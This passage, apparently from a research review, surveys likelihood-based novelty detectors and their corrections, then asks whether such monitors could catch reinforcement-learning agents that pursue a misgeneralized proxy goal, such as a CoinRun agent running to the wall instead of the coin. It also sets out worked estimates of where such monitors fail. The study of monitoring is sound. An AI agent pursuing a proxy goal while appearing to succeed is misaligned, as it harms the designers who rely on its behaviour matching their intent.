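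3. Draw many batches of M images from the validation set, with replacement, and record how far each batch's average −log p is from Ĥ. This resampling is called bootstrapping.
4. Set the threshold ε so that 99% of these distances fall below it.
5. Flag a new batch if

| (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − Ĥ | > ε

The table gives the share of novel batches the test flagged when the model was Glow. It flagged at most 2% of familiar batches.

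| Familiar → novel | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Larger batches help because the random variation in a batch's average shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, while the difference between the two datasets' averages stays the same. The test therefore works only if novel inputs have a different average likelihood from familiar ones. With Glow trained on celebrity faces (CelebA), CIFAR-10 photographs had an average even closer to Ĥ than unseen faces did, so no batch size would have helped. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even at M = 150.

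The robot with the jammed camera shows why typicality is harder to test on single inputs. Blank frames make up half of its ordinary operation and score about 5 bits below the average. The other scenes score about 5 bits above it, so a single-frame typicality test gives every frame the same score. A batch of ten works much better, because the average of ten blank frames is still 5 bits below the overall average, and ten independent ordinary frames would all be blank only about once in a thousand batches. But a robot's successive frames aren't independent. If it often faces the wall for ten frames in a row, the batch test will raise false alarms. An agent's monitor also has to wait for the batch to fill.

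The single-input problem is milder for photographs. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) scored single images by how far their log-likelihood was from the average. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.845 for house numbers but 0.458 for faces, worse than guessing.

A variant for flows skips the likelihood and checks whether the transformed input z lies near the shell, using the score |‖z‖ − √d|, where d is the number of dimensions. Nalisnick and colleagues found that it caught only 35% of SVHN batches at M = 25. One reason, explained in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022), is that the score uses only the length of z and ignores its direction. In 3,072 dimensions, a point with one coordinate at 55.4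 and zeros everywhere else has about the expected length, so it would pass, although it looks nothing like random noise.

Osada and colleagues propose a different score. They shift z by an amount that grows with its distance from the shell, run the flow backwards, and measure how far the resulting image is from the original. Their methods averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on large ImageNet photographs.

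### Subtracting the compressed length

Serrà and colleagues first measured how strongly likelihood depends on an image's complexity. They averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks, ending with a single colour, and the likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model rose at every step. They then compressed images from a dozen datasets with lossless compressors such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the compressed length had a correlation of −0.9 or stronger with the log-likelihood. For CIFAR-10 → SVHN, compressed length alone gave an AUROC of 0.077, almost the same as the 0.083 from the likelihood of Glow, a trained flow.

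Their correction subtracts the compressed length L(x) from the usual score, with both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A higher S means a more novel input. Suppose a familiar photograph takes 3.5 bits under the flow and 5.0 under the compressor, while an unfamiliar house number takes 2.4 and 3.0. The flow's score alone ranks the photograph as more novel. Subtracting the compressor's bits gives −1.5 for the photograph and −0.6 for the house number, so S correctly ranks the house number as more novel.

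The subtraction is also a likelihood ratio. A lossless compressor that encodes x in ℓ bits behaves like a model that gives x a probability of 2^−ℓ, so S measures how much better the compressor describes x than the flow does. In effect, the compressor supplies p(x | novel) in place of Bishop's constant density. It gives higher probability to images with some regularity, which are closer to what a camera or a game would produce.

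The table shows some of the AUROCs that Serrà and colleagues reported for models trained on CIFAR-10, using FLIF, a modern image compressor.

| Novel images | Glow, raw | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, raw | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
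| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

The correction fixed the worst reversals but helped much less with photographs that resemble the training data. The modest gains in the lower rows may also be overstated, because these comparisons used the model's own training images as the familiar ones. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs should have an AUROC of 0.5, but with the corrected Glow score they had 0.618. Part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 therefore probably reflects the difference between training images and any new images.

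The result also depends on the compressor. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the novel data, the AUROC was 0.787 with PNG and 0.974 with JPEG2000. With FashionMNIST as the training data and MNIST as the novel data, JPEG2000 did worst, at 0.493, and FLIF scored 0.997. An operator who doesn't know which shift will occur has no obvious way to choose a compressor.

The complexity correction relies on the unstated assumption that a general-purpose compressor has a bigger advantage over the model on novel inputs than on familiar ones. That is plausible for simple novel images, which compress very well. Complex novel images have a large compressed length L, so subtracting it makes them look more familiar. Serrà and colleagues expected the model to assign such images a likelihood low enough that they would still stand out, but this doesn't always happen.

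### Dividing by a background model

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses a second trained model instead of a compressor. It treats each input as having a background part, such as the black area around a digit, and a semantic part, which contains what is specific to the training data. If the two parts are independent, the likelihood of the input is the product of their likelihoods, and a large background can dominate it. Across the paper's clothing and digit images, the share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-likelihood.

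To isolate the semantic part, they train a background model on corrupted copies of the training data. The corruption replaces each value with a random one at some fixed rate, usually 10% to 20%, which destroys meaningful structure but leaves the general statistics. The score is

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

and a low value means a novel input. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels.

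Ren and colleagues' likelihood-ratio correction raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for FashionMNIST → MNIST and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 → SVHN. They chose the corruption rate using other novel data, such as pictures of letters in the FashionMNIST experiment, and show that simulated novel data can also be used.

The likelihood ratio also improved detection on DNA, in one of the few tests outside images. The familiar data were fragments of 250 DNA letters from 10 classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the novel data came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. The misleading background statistic was the share of the letters G and C, which varies widely between bacteria. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755. At a threshold that catches 80% of novel fragments, it still flagged 47% of familiar ones, compared with 66% for raw likelihood. Detection was easier for bacteria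 that were genetically further from the familiar classes.

The likelihood-ratio correction assumes that novel inputs share their background with the training data and differ in the semantic part. If the background has changed instead, the ratio may cancel the evidence the operator needs. The correction also assumes that random corruption removes the right structure, which the operator can't check without some idea of how the inputs will shift.

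### Refitting the model and combining statistics

The second model can also be fitted to the test input itself. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, observed that many existing corrections fail on variational autoencoders. Their score starts from the trained model, optimizes it further on the single input under test, and measures the improvement:

regret(x) = log p_refitted(x) − log p_trained(x)

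Likelihood regret measures how much the likelihood of an input rises when a variational autoencoder's encoder is optimized for that input alone. The assumption is that a familiar input leaves little room for improvement and an unfamiliar one leaves a lot. In experiments by Xiao et al. (2020), regret gave the best overall detection for variational autoencoders. But the optimization has to run again for every input, which would take a lot of computation for an agent that receives many frames per second.

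*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* extends typicality to several statistics. For a flow, these are the log-likelihood and its two components, the bell-curve term and the volume term. The method fits a smooth one-dimensional density to each statistic's values on the training data, then adds up the log-densities of a new input's values. A house number with an ordinary likelihood could still have an unusual volume term. The method needs no examples of novel data, but it works only if at least one of the chosen statistics is unusual for such data.

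### How have these corrections held up?

Two studies tested new methods on single images and re-ran the older scores as baselines. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) used a residual flow. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) used a continuous flow, which moves each point along a smooth path between image and noise instead of through a stack of layers. Both used PNG for the complexity correction. The figures are AUROCs.

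| Score | Source | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | SVHN → CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 → CelebA | CelebA → CIFAR-10 | CelebA → SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | Kim and Yoon | 0.026 | 0.997 | 0.635 | 0.582 | 0.016 |
| Typicality | Kim and Yoon | 0.887 | 0.994 | 0.363 | 0.608 | 0.949 |
| Complexity | Kim and Yoon | 0.794 | 0.991 | 0.625 | 0.574 | 0.800 |
| Background ratio | Kim and Yoon | 0.851 | 0.964 | 0.702 | 0.183 | 0.446 |
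| Raw likelihood | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.105 | 0.980 | 0.496 | 0.728 | 0.179 |
| Typicality | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.790 | 0.954 | 0.421 | 0.688 | 0.656 |
| Complexity | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.782 | 0.729 | 0.615 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Density of states | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.802 | 0.984 | 0.432 | 0.717 | 0.776 |

Every correction fixes the score on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, the pair that made the problem famous, but each falls below 0.5 on some other pair. Typicality fails on CIFAR-10 → CelebA because the likelihoods of faces overlap with those of CIFAR-10 photographs and vary less, so a typical face's likelihood is closer to the CIFAR-10 mean than a typical CIFAR-10 photograph's is. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN, Bomatter and colleagues found that the images typicality ranked as most novel were ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds.

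Corrections can also break a score that worked. For MNIST → FashionMNIST, where the novel images are more complex, Kim and Yoon measured 0.979 for raw likelihood, 0.341 for the complexity correction and 0.087 for the background ratio. They used one corruption rate for all ten of their dataset pairs, so tuning the rate might have improved the ratio's result.

The two studies got very different results for the complexity correction on CelebA → SVHN, 0.800 and 0.077. They used different flows, but it isn't clear that this explains the gap. Results also conflict for WAIC, a score that lowers the average likelihood of several models by the amount their likelihoods differ. Its originators reported an AUROC of 1.000 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, but Bomatter and colleagues got 0.332. A single published figure for one of these methods is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work with another model.

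### Looking for structure in the noise

The new method from Bomatter and colleagues, called SITN, does not use likelihood at all. A well-trained flow turns familiar images into noise whose 3,072 values look like independent draws from one bell curve. SITN treats the values from a single image as a statistical sample and tests them for two properties:

- **Shape.** The Anderson–Darling statistic measures how far the distribution of the values departs from a bell curve.
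- **Independence.** A Fourier transform splits the values into frequencies. For pure noise, the standard deviation of the power across frequencies equals its mean. Repeating patterns raise this ratio above 1.

SITN converts each statistic to a percentile among held-out familiar images and takes the higher of the two as its score. The point with one coordinate at 55.4 and zeros elsewhere would pass a test of length but badly fail a test of shape.

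SITN scored 0.946 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, 0.910 on CelebA → CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on CelebA → SVHN. Its lowest score among the dataset pairs was 0.671, on CIFAR-10 → CelebA. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 photographs altered in 19 ways such as blur, fog and added noise, SITN averaged 0.85, compared with 0.78 for density of states, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for raw likelihood. It did worst on changed contrast, scoring 0.60, and typicality and density of states both did better on that alteration.

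SITN gives some ordinary photographs its highest scores because large patches of plain background remain visible in the noise even when the image is familiar. This could matter for simple games with flat backgrounds, though nobody tested any here. SITN also depends on real networks leaving visible structure in the noise they produce from unfamiliar images. A perfect flow turns familiar images as a group into pure noise, but it may do the same to a particular unfamiliar image. Le Lan and Dinh's argument about coordinates explains why: an invertible map can leave the bell curve unchanged while moving an odd point to an ordinary position.

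### Measuring a diffusion model's uncertainty

Diffusion models show the complexity bias too. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found it in the parts of the likelihood bound that come from low noise levels, and proposed a complexity-corrected ratio for them.

Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, use the model's uncertainty instead. Adding noise to an image leaves many clean images that could have produced the result, and a covariance matrix describes how these candidates vary. Its largest eigenvalues give the amount of variation in the directions where the candidates differ most. If D is the denoising network, x_t the noisy image and σ_t the noise level, the matrix is

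Cov[x | x_t] = σ_t² ∇D(x_t)

so the uncertainty depends on how strongly the denoiser's output responds to small changes in its input. The method estimates the top few eigenvalues by nudging the noisy image in opposite directions and comparing the outputs. It then averages over repeated draws of noise, standardizes the result at each noise level against the training images, and adds up the levels. A high total means a novel input.

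EigenScore averaged an AUROC of 0.869 over 12 dataset pairs drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. The next best method, which scores how well a diffusion model reconstructs an image, averaged 0.817, and typicality averaged 0.701. EigenScore stood out most on CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100, where it scored 0.884 and no other method in the comparison exceeded 0.618. But it scored only 0.652 with those two datasets swapped, and 0.683 on CIFAR-100 → SVHN.

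These figures come from settings tuned on validation data. With one fixed setting for every pair, the average was 0.834, and CIFAR-100 → CelebA fell from 0.700 to 0.448. The fixed setting used three eigenvalues, five noise levels and 20 repetitions. It requires about 600 denoiser runs for each round of estimation on a single image. Five repetitions did almost as well as 20.

Shoushtari and colleagues argue that uncertainty must be higher on novel inputs because a denoiser trained on familiar images makes larger errors on novel ones. Their inequality shows only that this denoiser does worse on novel images than a denoiser trained on those images would. A detector has to compare errors on novel images with errors on familiar ones, and simple novel images may be easy to denoise even for a model trained on other images. This is another form of the entropy problem. Denoising error by itself averaged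 only 0.652 in their tests, so the gain comes from keeping the leading eigenvalues, and that gain is an experimental finding with no theoretical guarantee.

### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon's method, SPEM, starts from the identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem used, in which low entropy raises a novel source's average likelihood. Adding random noise to novel images raises their entropy and so should lower their likelihood. In a trial with Glow, adding a little noise only to the images of house numbers brought the AUROC close to 1.

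A real detector doesn't know which images are novel, so SPEM uses a second network to decide how much noise to add. It takes features from ResNet-152, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and finds the training image whose features are most similar to those of the test image. If the similarity is λ, the noise has standard deviation

(1 − λ) · α

with α set to 0.4. The flow then computes the likelihood of the noisy image as usual.

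On CIFAR-10 → SVHN this raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.992, and on CIFAR-10 → CelebA from 0.635 to 0.983. The lowest of the ten results was 0.921, for FashionMNIST → MNIST. None of the older corrections in the comparison was nearly as consistent.

However, the density model contributes little to that success. Using λ alone as the score, with no flow, gave 0.995 and 0.989 on the same two CIFAR-10 pairs, and matched or beat SPEM on nearly all ten. When Kim and Yoon removed the test image and gave the flow only the noise, at a level set by λ, the results were about as good. The flow was in effect measuring the noise level, which was determined by the classifier's features.

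They acknowledge that SPEM does not surpass similarity alone on these datasets, and they also tested it with a deliberately unreliable similarity. With SVHN as the familiar data, random values of λ gave an AUROC of about 0.76 on their own and SPEM reached 0.78 to 0.82, which shows that the flow can add information. But raw likelihood already scores above 0.99 on those three pairs, so adding the random λ made the flow's score much worse.

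A final experiment used MNIST-C, in which the novel images are altered versions of the familiar digits. SPEM scored above 0.96 on 11 of the 15 alterations, including fog, blur and added stripes. The other four change a digit's geometry but leave its complexity much the same. SPEM scored 0.618 on rotated digits, 0.698 on sheared digits, 0.768 on rescaled digits, and 0.703 on digits that were only moved within the frame, the alteration most like moving a coin.

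## Do the changes that expose a wrong goal alter the density?

Most tests of novelty scores swap one image collection for another, so nearly every pixel of a novel image comes from an unfamiliar source. Moving the coin in CoinRun is a much smaller change. The coin and the end wall both appear throughout training, and the test levels add no new objects but only separate the two. Goal-relevant shifts like this break a correlation in the training data.

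### Would a density model reject the new combination?

In the training levels, the coin is always next to the wall, so the true training density is zero for any frame that shows the coin elsewhere. A detector with access to that density would flag every such frame, however small the coin is.

A fitted density model learns only from samples. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the model with the highest possible likelihood would give positive density only to its training images, and so would reject even unseen images from the same collection. In CoinRun, such a model would raise an alarm at every new level. A usable model has to accept new layouts but reject new coin positions, and nothing in the training levels distinguishes these two kinds of novelty. The agent faced much the same ambiguity when it learned its goal, and there is no particular reason to expect the density model to resolve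 it the way the designer would.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, trained variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (image generators that do not compute a density) on simple pictures, then checked which new combinations of features the models produced. One set of pictures showed a coloured disc that varied in size, position and share of red, with about 2,000 possible combinations. When the training set contained 10 or 20 of these combinations, the models reproduced them almost exactly. With about 100, they also generated many combinations absent from training. Changing the size of the network or the number of training images made no difference.

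In another experiment, one arrangement of shapes appeared in only a few of its possible colours in the training data. When there were 16 possible combinations of shapes and colours, the model rarely gave the arrangement a new colour, but when there were 81, it used all the colours about equally often. A density that behaved as the model did with 81 combinations would be barely lower for a new combination than for a familiar one.

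CoinRun's varied levels suggest that a density model would accept new combinations there too. But Zhao and colleagues also found that when every training disc sat at the same place in the picture, the models learned that location precisely, even though other features varied. This is encouraging for Maze I, where the cheese always lies in one corner of the picture, but less so for CoinRun, where the view moves with the agent and the model has to learn how two objects relate.

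How well a generator handles new combinations also depends on the type of model. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), Farid, Sahay and colleagues trained generators on four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smile in celebrity photographs, then requested the other four. A diffusion model produced them well, but MaskGIT, which builds images from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, often produced distorted faces. In tests on simple shapes, making MaskGIT predict continuous values instead of tokens removed much of the difference.

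A token-based model might therefore penalize a moved coin more than a flow would, but this is a guess, because Farid and colleagues measured the generated images and not their likelihood. They also gave their generators labels for the features. When they left out each label 10% of the time during training, even the diffusion model failed on several new combinations. A monitor's density model usually gets no labels.

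### How large would the signal be?

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. Suppose the log-likelihoods of ordinary levels have a standard deviation of 0.2 bits per dimension, or about 2,460 bits per frame, because some levels have busier scenery than others. Suppose also that moving the coin lowers the frame's log-likelihood by 50 bits, which makes its density under the model about 10¹⁵ times lower.

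The shift in standard deviations is

d = 50 / 2,460 ≈ 0.02

If the scores of familiar and changed frames both follow bell curves with this spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2) ≈ 0.506

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The detector is barely better than guessing. At a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary frames, it would flag 5.2% of the frames with a moved coin.

Averaging over many levels reduces the random variation. To flag only 5% of ordinary batches and catch 90% of changed ones, the test needs

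n = ((1.645 + 1.282) / d)² ≈ 21,000 levels

The two constants are the points on the bell curve with 5% and 10% of the area above them. The levels have to be independent, so extra frames from the same level would add little because they share its scenery. The agent would have pursued the wrong goal in thousands of levels before the alarm came.

If moving the coin instead lowers the frame's log-likelihood by 5,000 bits, the shift is about two standard deviations. The AUROC rises to 0.925, three levels are enough for the batch test, and a single-frame test with 5% false alarms catches about 65% of the changed frames. The answer therefore depends on the size of the drop, which nobody can determine from the training data.

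A model can learn the rule and still need few extra bits to encode a frame that breaks it. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in a million to the coin being away from the wall, and in that case treats all 4,096 pixel positions as equally likely. The exception takes 20 bits and the position another 12, for a total of 32. Failing to predict what the coin looks like would not easily account for 5,000 bits either. If the coin covers 8 by 8 pixels, it has 192 values, and writing them out in full at 8 bits each takes only 1,536 bits. To reach 5,000 bits, the model would have to treat a coin in that place as all but impossible.

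The coin is always beside the end wall in the training levels, so a flow could learn to assign a much lower density to levels where it is elsewhere. But flows rely heavily on neighbouring pixels, and the pixels inside a coin are the same whether it is surrounded by sky or beside a wall. For a flow fitted to raw pixels, a small drop in density seems more likely. The end wall without the coin may even look less novel than usual, because it has one object fewer.

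The corrections to likelihood change this calculation by different amounts:

| Score | Spread between ordinary levels (bits) | AUROC if the coin costs 50 bits | Levels needed at 50 bits | AUROC if the coin costs 5,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 2,460 | 0.506 | 21,000 | 0.925 |
| Typicality | 2,460 | 0.500 | 25,000 | 0.861 |
| Complexity correction | 1,100 | 0.513 | 4,100 | 0.999 |
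| Background ratio | 250 | 0.557 | 210 | 1.000 |

Typicality does slightly worse than raw likelihood because it also has to flag unusually high likelihoods. The row for the complexity correction assumes that compressed length varies as much as likelihood, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. Subtracting compressed length then removes more than half of the spread in likelihood. The coin probably compresses to about the same length wherever it is, so the 50 bits remain.

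The calculation for the background ratio makes the most favourable assumptions. It assumes that the second model reproduces the scenery well enough to remove nine tenths of the spread, and that it has not learned where the coin belongs. The second assumption is doubtful because corrupting 10% to 20% of the pixel values, as Ren and colleagues usually did, would leave most of the coin and the wall visible, so the background model could also learn where the coin belongs. If moving the coin also lowered the background model's log-likelihood by 45 bits, only 5 bits would remain in the ratio, and the AUROC would fall back to 0.506.

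### Evidence from factory inspection

Researchers have made related measurements on photographs of manufactured goods, where they distinguish structural defects, such as scratches, from logical anomalies. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) defines a logical anomaly as one that breaks a rule about the presence, number, position or combination of parts. The moved coin fits this definition.

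In *VID-AD*, Nakata, Zou and colleagues (2026) built a dataset in which every anomaly is logical. In one of its ten scenarios, orange balls belong in the top compartments of a case and white balls in the bottom ones. In another, a fork, a plate and a spoon must lie in that order. They trained detectors only on correct arrangements, under five conditions including dim light and a cluttered background.

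A variational autoencoder that scored each image by its reconstruction error had a mean AUROC of 0.452. PaDiM, which compares the features of image patches with those of normal images, had 0.378. Both are worse than random guessing, which would score 0.5. The best existing method, which first divides the image into its component parts, reached 0.662.

Nakata and colleagues' method did much better, at 0.831. A vision-language model describes each image, and a text model then checks whether the description resembles those of correct images. But the vision-language model's instructions for each scenario list the relevant properties to report, such as colour, count and region. An operator who could write such instructions for an agent would already suspect that the coin's position mattered. Each task also had only 50 training images, far fewer than a game-playing agent sees, so the other methods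 might improve with more data.

Results on an older dataset, MVTec LOCO, are less discouraging. *Revisiting Deep Feature Reconstruction for Logical and Structural Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2024) tested two normalizing flows fitted to the features of pretrained networks. CFLOW had an AUROC of 0.718 on structural defects and 0.714 on logical ones, and FastFlow had 0.708 on both. PatchCore, which looks for unfamiliar patches, had 0.867 on structural defects but 0.784 on logical ones. Some density models can therefore detect logical anomalies to some degree, at least when they work on learned features. But an AUROC near 0.71 would mean many false alarms, and both flows did worse on bags of screws with the wrong contents, with 0.607 for CFLOW and 0.640 for FastFlow.

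### Does a strong correlation in training weaken detection?

In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds and varied how often the background matched the bird, using 50%, 70% and 90% of pictures. The novel images included landscapes without birds. They scored novelty from the classifier's outputs and set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar pictures.

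The detector missed 60% of the empty landscapes when the background matched half the time, and 74% when it matched 90% of the time. With only four runs per setting and a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, that increase is weak evidence by itself. The increase was larger for unrelated images. The detector missed 44% of house numbers, up from 15%, and 57% of scenes from the iSUN collection, up from 20%. The classifiers had evidently come to rely on the background, since they labelled 94% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds.

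A score based on distances between the classifier's internal features helped only with the unrelated images. At a correlation of 70%, it missed less than 1% of them but 69% of the empty landscapes.

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) repeated the bird comparison with 11 existing detectors and a new one. Performance again generally fell as the correlation rose from 50% to 90%, mostly for scores based on the classifier's outputs. However, the distance to the nearest training images in a pretrained network's features still had an AUROC of 0.986 on the bird pictures at the strongest correlation. The same score had an AUROC of only 0.545 on celebrity photographs, where the classes were hair colours and the novel images were bald men. The harm from a correlation evidently depends heavily on the features and the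 data.

These experiments used classifiers, and the novel images had no bird or no hair. The closest equivalent of a moved coin would be a waterbird on land, which both studies count as a familiar image. Zohrabi and colleagues designed their detector to form separate reference points for such minority images so that it would accept them more readily. That is sensible for a classifier that should recognize a waterbird anywhere, but a monitor for wrong goals has to flag unusual combinations of familiar features.

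### When the exception is already in the training data

A wrong goal can survive even when training includes levels that expose it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls a level distinguishing if a policy that is perfect for the proxy goal can fall well short on the intended one. The experimenters built three grid worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%:

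- **Cheese in the corner.** The cheese is usually in the top left corner of a maze. In distinguishing levels it is elsewhere.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese and a dish usually share a square. In distinguishing levels they are apart.
- **Keys and chests.** Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

In tests on distinguishing levels only, agents trained with domain randomization in the corner and key worlds pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In the dish world, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of training levels largely corrected the CoinRun agent, but the same share would have been too small in the corner and key worlds.

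Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that is perfect on all other levels loses at most α in average reward, even if it fails on every distinguishing level. When α is 1%, a mouse that always runs to the corner is within 0.01 of the best possible average reward. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may settle on that policy.

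For a novelty detector, these levels are familiar. Let f be the share of training levels that the detector flags, h the share of distinguishing levels it flags, and g the share of the others. Then

f = α·h + (1 − α)·g, so h ≤ f / α

If distinguishing levels make up 5% of training and the operator sets the threshold to flag 1% of training levels, the detector can catch at most a fifth of the distinguishing levels. This limit applies to any detector that scores levels by their appearance, however good its model, as long as the distinguishing levels in deployment come from the same source as those in training. They did in these experiments, which tested no detectors. When distinguishing levels are much rarer than the false-alarm rate, a good enough detector could in principle flag them all.

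Rare exceptions may be more useful for training than for detection. In the corner world, every method that concentrated training on levels with a large shortfall learned to pursue the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most flexible method succeeded in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested when it was given the exact best score for each level. But with estimated best scores, it did worse than domain randomization in the key world.

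### Changes that no single frame shows

The key world also changes the number of objects. If training includes no distinguishing levels and the whole maze is in view, a frame with 10 keys is new in itself, because every training level had 3. Whether a fitted model would treat it as new depends on the size of the change. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on pictures with exactly three objects, the models typically generated pictures with two to five. A model like that would probably treat a frame with four keys as familiar, but perhaps not one with ten.

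If the agent sees only part of the maze, even a large change can be undetectable in a single frame. A view with one key and one chest could come from either kind of level. To tell them apart, a monitor would have to keep a running count of keys and chests across frames, which a density fitted to single frames doesn't do.

Changes in order or timing can be even harder to detect. When an agent in an experiment by Shah and colleagues followed a partner to coloured spheres in the wrong order, each frame presumably showed the usual spheres and partner. A density fitted to sequences of frames might register an unusual order. But if the right order differed between training episodes, the wrong order could be one that a correct partner had followed in another episode, and only the negative reward would reveal the mistake. Similarly, if their shield-collecting agent sometimes destroyed all the monsters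 within its 25-step training episodes, a frame without monsters would look ordinary at step 150 too. These are inferences from how the environments work, not measurements of a detector.

### Two agents, one score

Even a detector that reliably flags the moved coin cannot predict whether the agent will fail. Suppose two agents train on the same levels and both earn full reward, but one learns to get the coin and the other learns to reach the wall. When the coin moves, both agents start from the same frame, so a density fitted to those levels gives both the same score, even though one agent then collects the coin and the other runs past it.

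Suppose 100 agents are trained this way, and 70 of them learn to reach the wall. A perfect novelty detector raises an alarm for all 100, including the 30 that would have done the right thing. No threshold can separate the two groups because their scores are identical, so the detector's AUROC for predicting which agents will fail is 0.5.

The situation is plausible, because in the CoinRun experiments by Langosco and colleagues, the part of the system that chose actions and the part that estimated reward learned different proxies from the same training. The argument also applies to one agent with two designers. Suppose one designer wanted the Maze II agent to seek lines and the other wanted it to seek yellow objects. The frame and its density would be the same for both designers.

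The argument covers only scores computed from observations alone, not scores that include the agent's actions or internal activity. It also holds only while both agents have seen the same frames. Once one agent turns towards the coin and the other doesn't, their views differ, and a monitor could use the difference.

One reply is that the monitor doesn't need to identify which agent will fail. If an alarm makes the agent stop and ask a person what to do, a false alarm about a coin-seeking agent leads to one unnecessary question. That question is still reasonable, since the training data didn't settle whether the goal was the coin or the wall. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also suggests asking an expert when the agent meets an unfamiliar situation, as an option when no distinguishing level is available before deployment.

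This reply is good when asking takes little time or effort, but novelty still isn't the same as ambiguity. A new background colour is unfamiliar even though both goals still lead to the same route, so many of the questions would be irrelevant. A low density for the whole frame also doesn't identify the coin as the thing to ask about. And asking helps only if the moved coin triggers the alarm before the agent passes it. With a penalty of 50 bits, none of the four scores in the worked example would reliably do that.

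## How well do these detectors catch shifts that break an agent's capabilities?

Most tests of novelty detectors on agents use faults such as noisy sensors, stuck engines and slipping grippers, rather than wrong goals. These faults can stop an agent from acting competently whatever its goal is. Detectors often catch them well, though results vary greatly between faults.

### A lunar lander with nine faults

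For OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues used LunarLander, a simple game in which an agent lands a spacecraft. At each step the agent receives eight numbers describing the craft's position, velocity, tilt and rate of rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground. It then fires the left, right or main engine, or does nothing. The researchers fitted eight detectors to 30 ordinary trajectories from one trained agent. They introduced each of nine faults into 20 further trajectories of up to 500 steps, always starting at step 166.

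The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. A delay of 334 steps means that the alarm never sounded.

| Fault | What changes | Best detector | AUROC | FPR95 | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Every reading contains random errors | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Dropout | Random readings become zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
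| Correlation break | Some readings swap places in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Regime switch | Readings jump to a new range | Kernel density | 0.997 | 1% | 0.0 |
| Observation delay | Readings arrive several steps late | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 322.8 |
| Stuck actuator | The craft keeps repeating one engine command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% | 45.3 |
| Dynamics scaling | Every change of state is larger | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297.3 |
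| Action-conditioned dynamics | Changes are larger only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334.0 |
| Gradual drift | Changes grow larger over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326.1 |

Of the eight detectors, which include no normalizing flows, kernel density estimation is the closest to those discussed so far. It places a small bump of probability on every training state and adds the bumps up, so a state far from all of them gets a low density. The time-series detector summarizes a sliding window of recent steps with statistics such as averages and slopes. PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model) uses several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and its score is the smallest error among their sampled predictions.

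Across the nine faults, kernel density averaged an AUROC of 0.730, an FPR95 of 61% and a delay of 163 steps. PEDM had the highest AUROC, at 0.874, but its delay was 272 steps. The time-series detector had a slightly lower AUROC, at 0.839, and a delay of only 49 steps.

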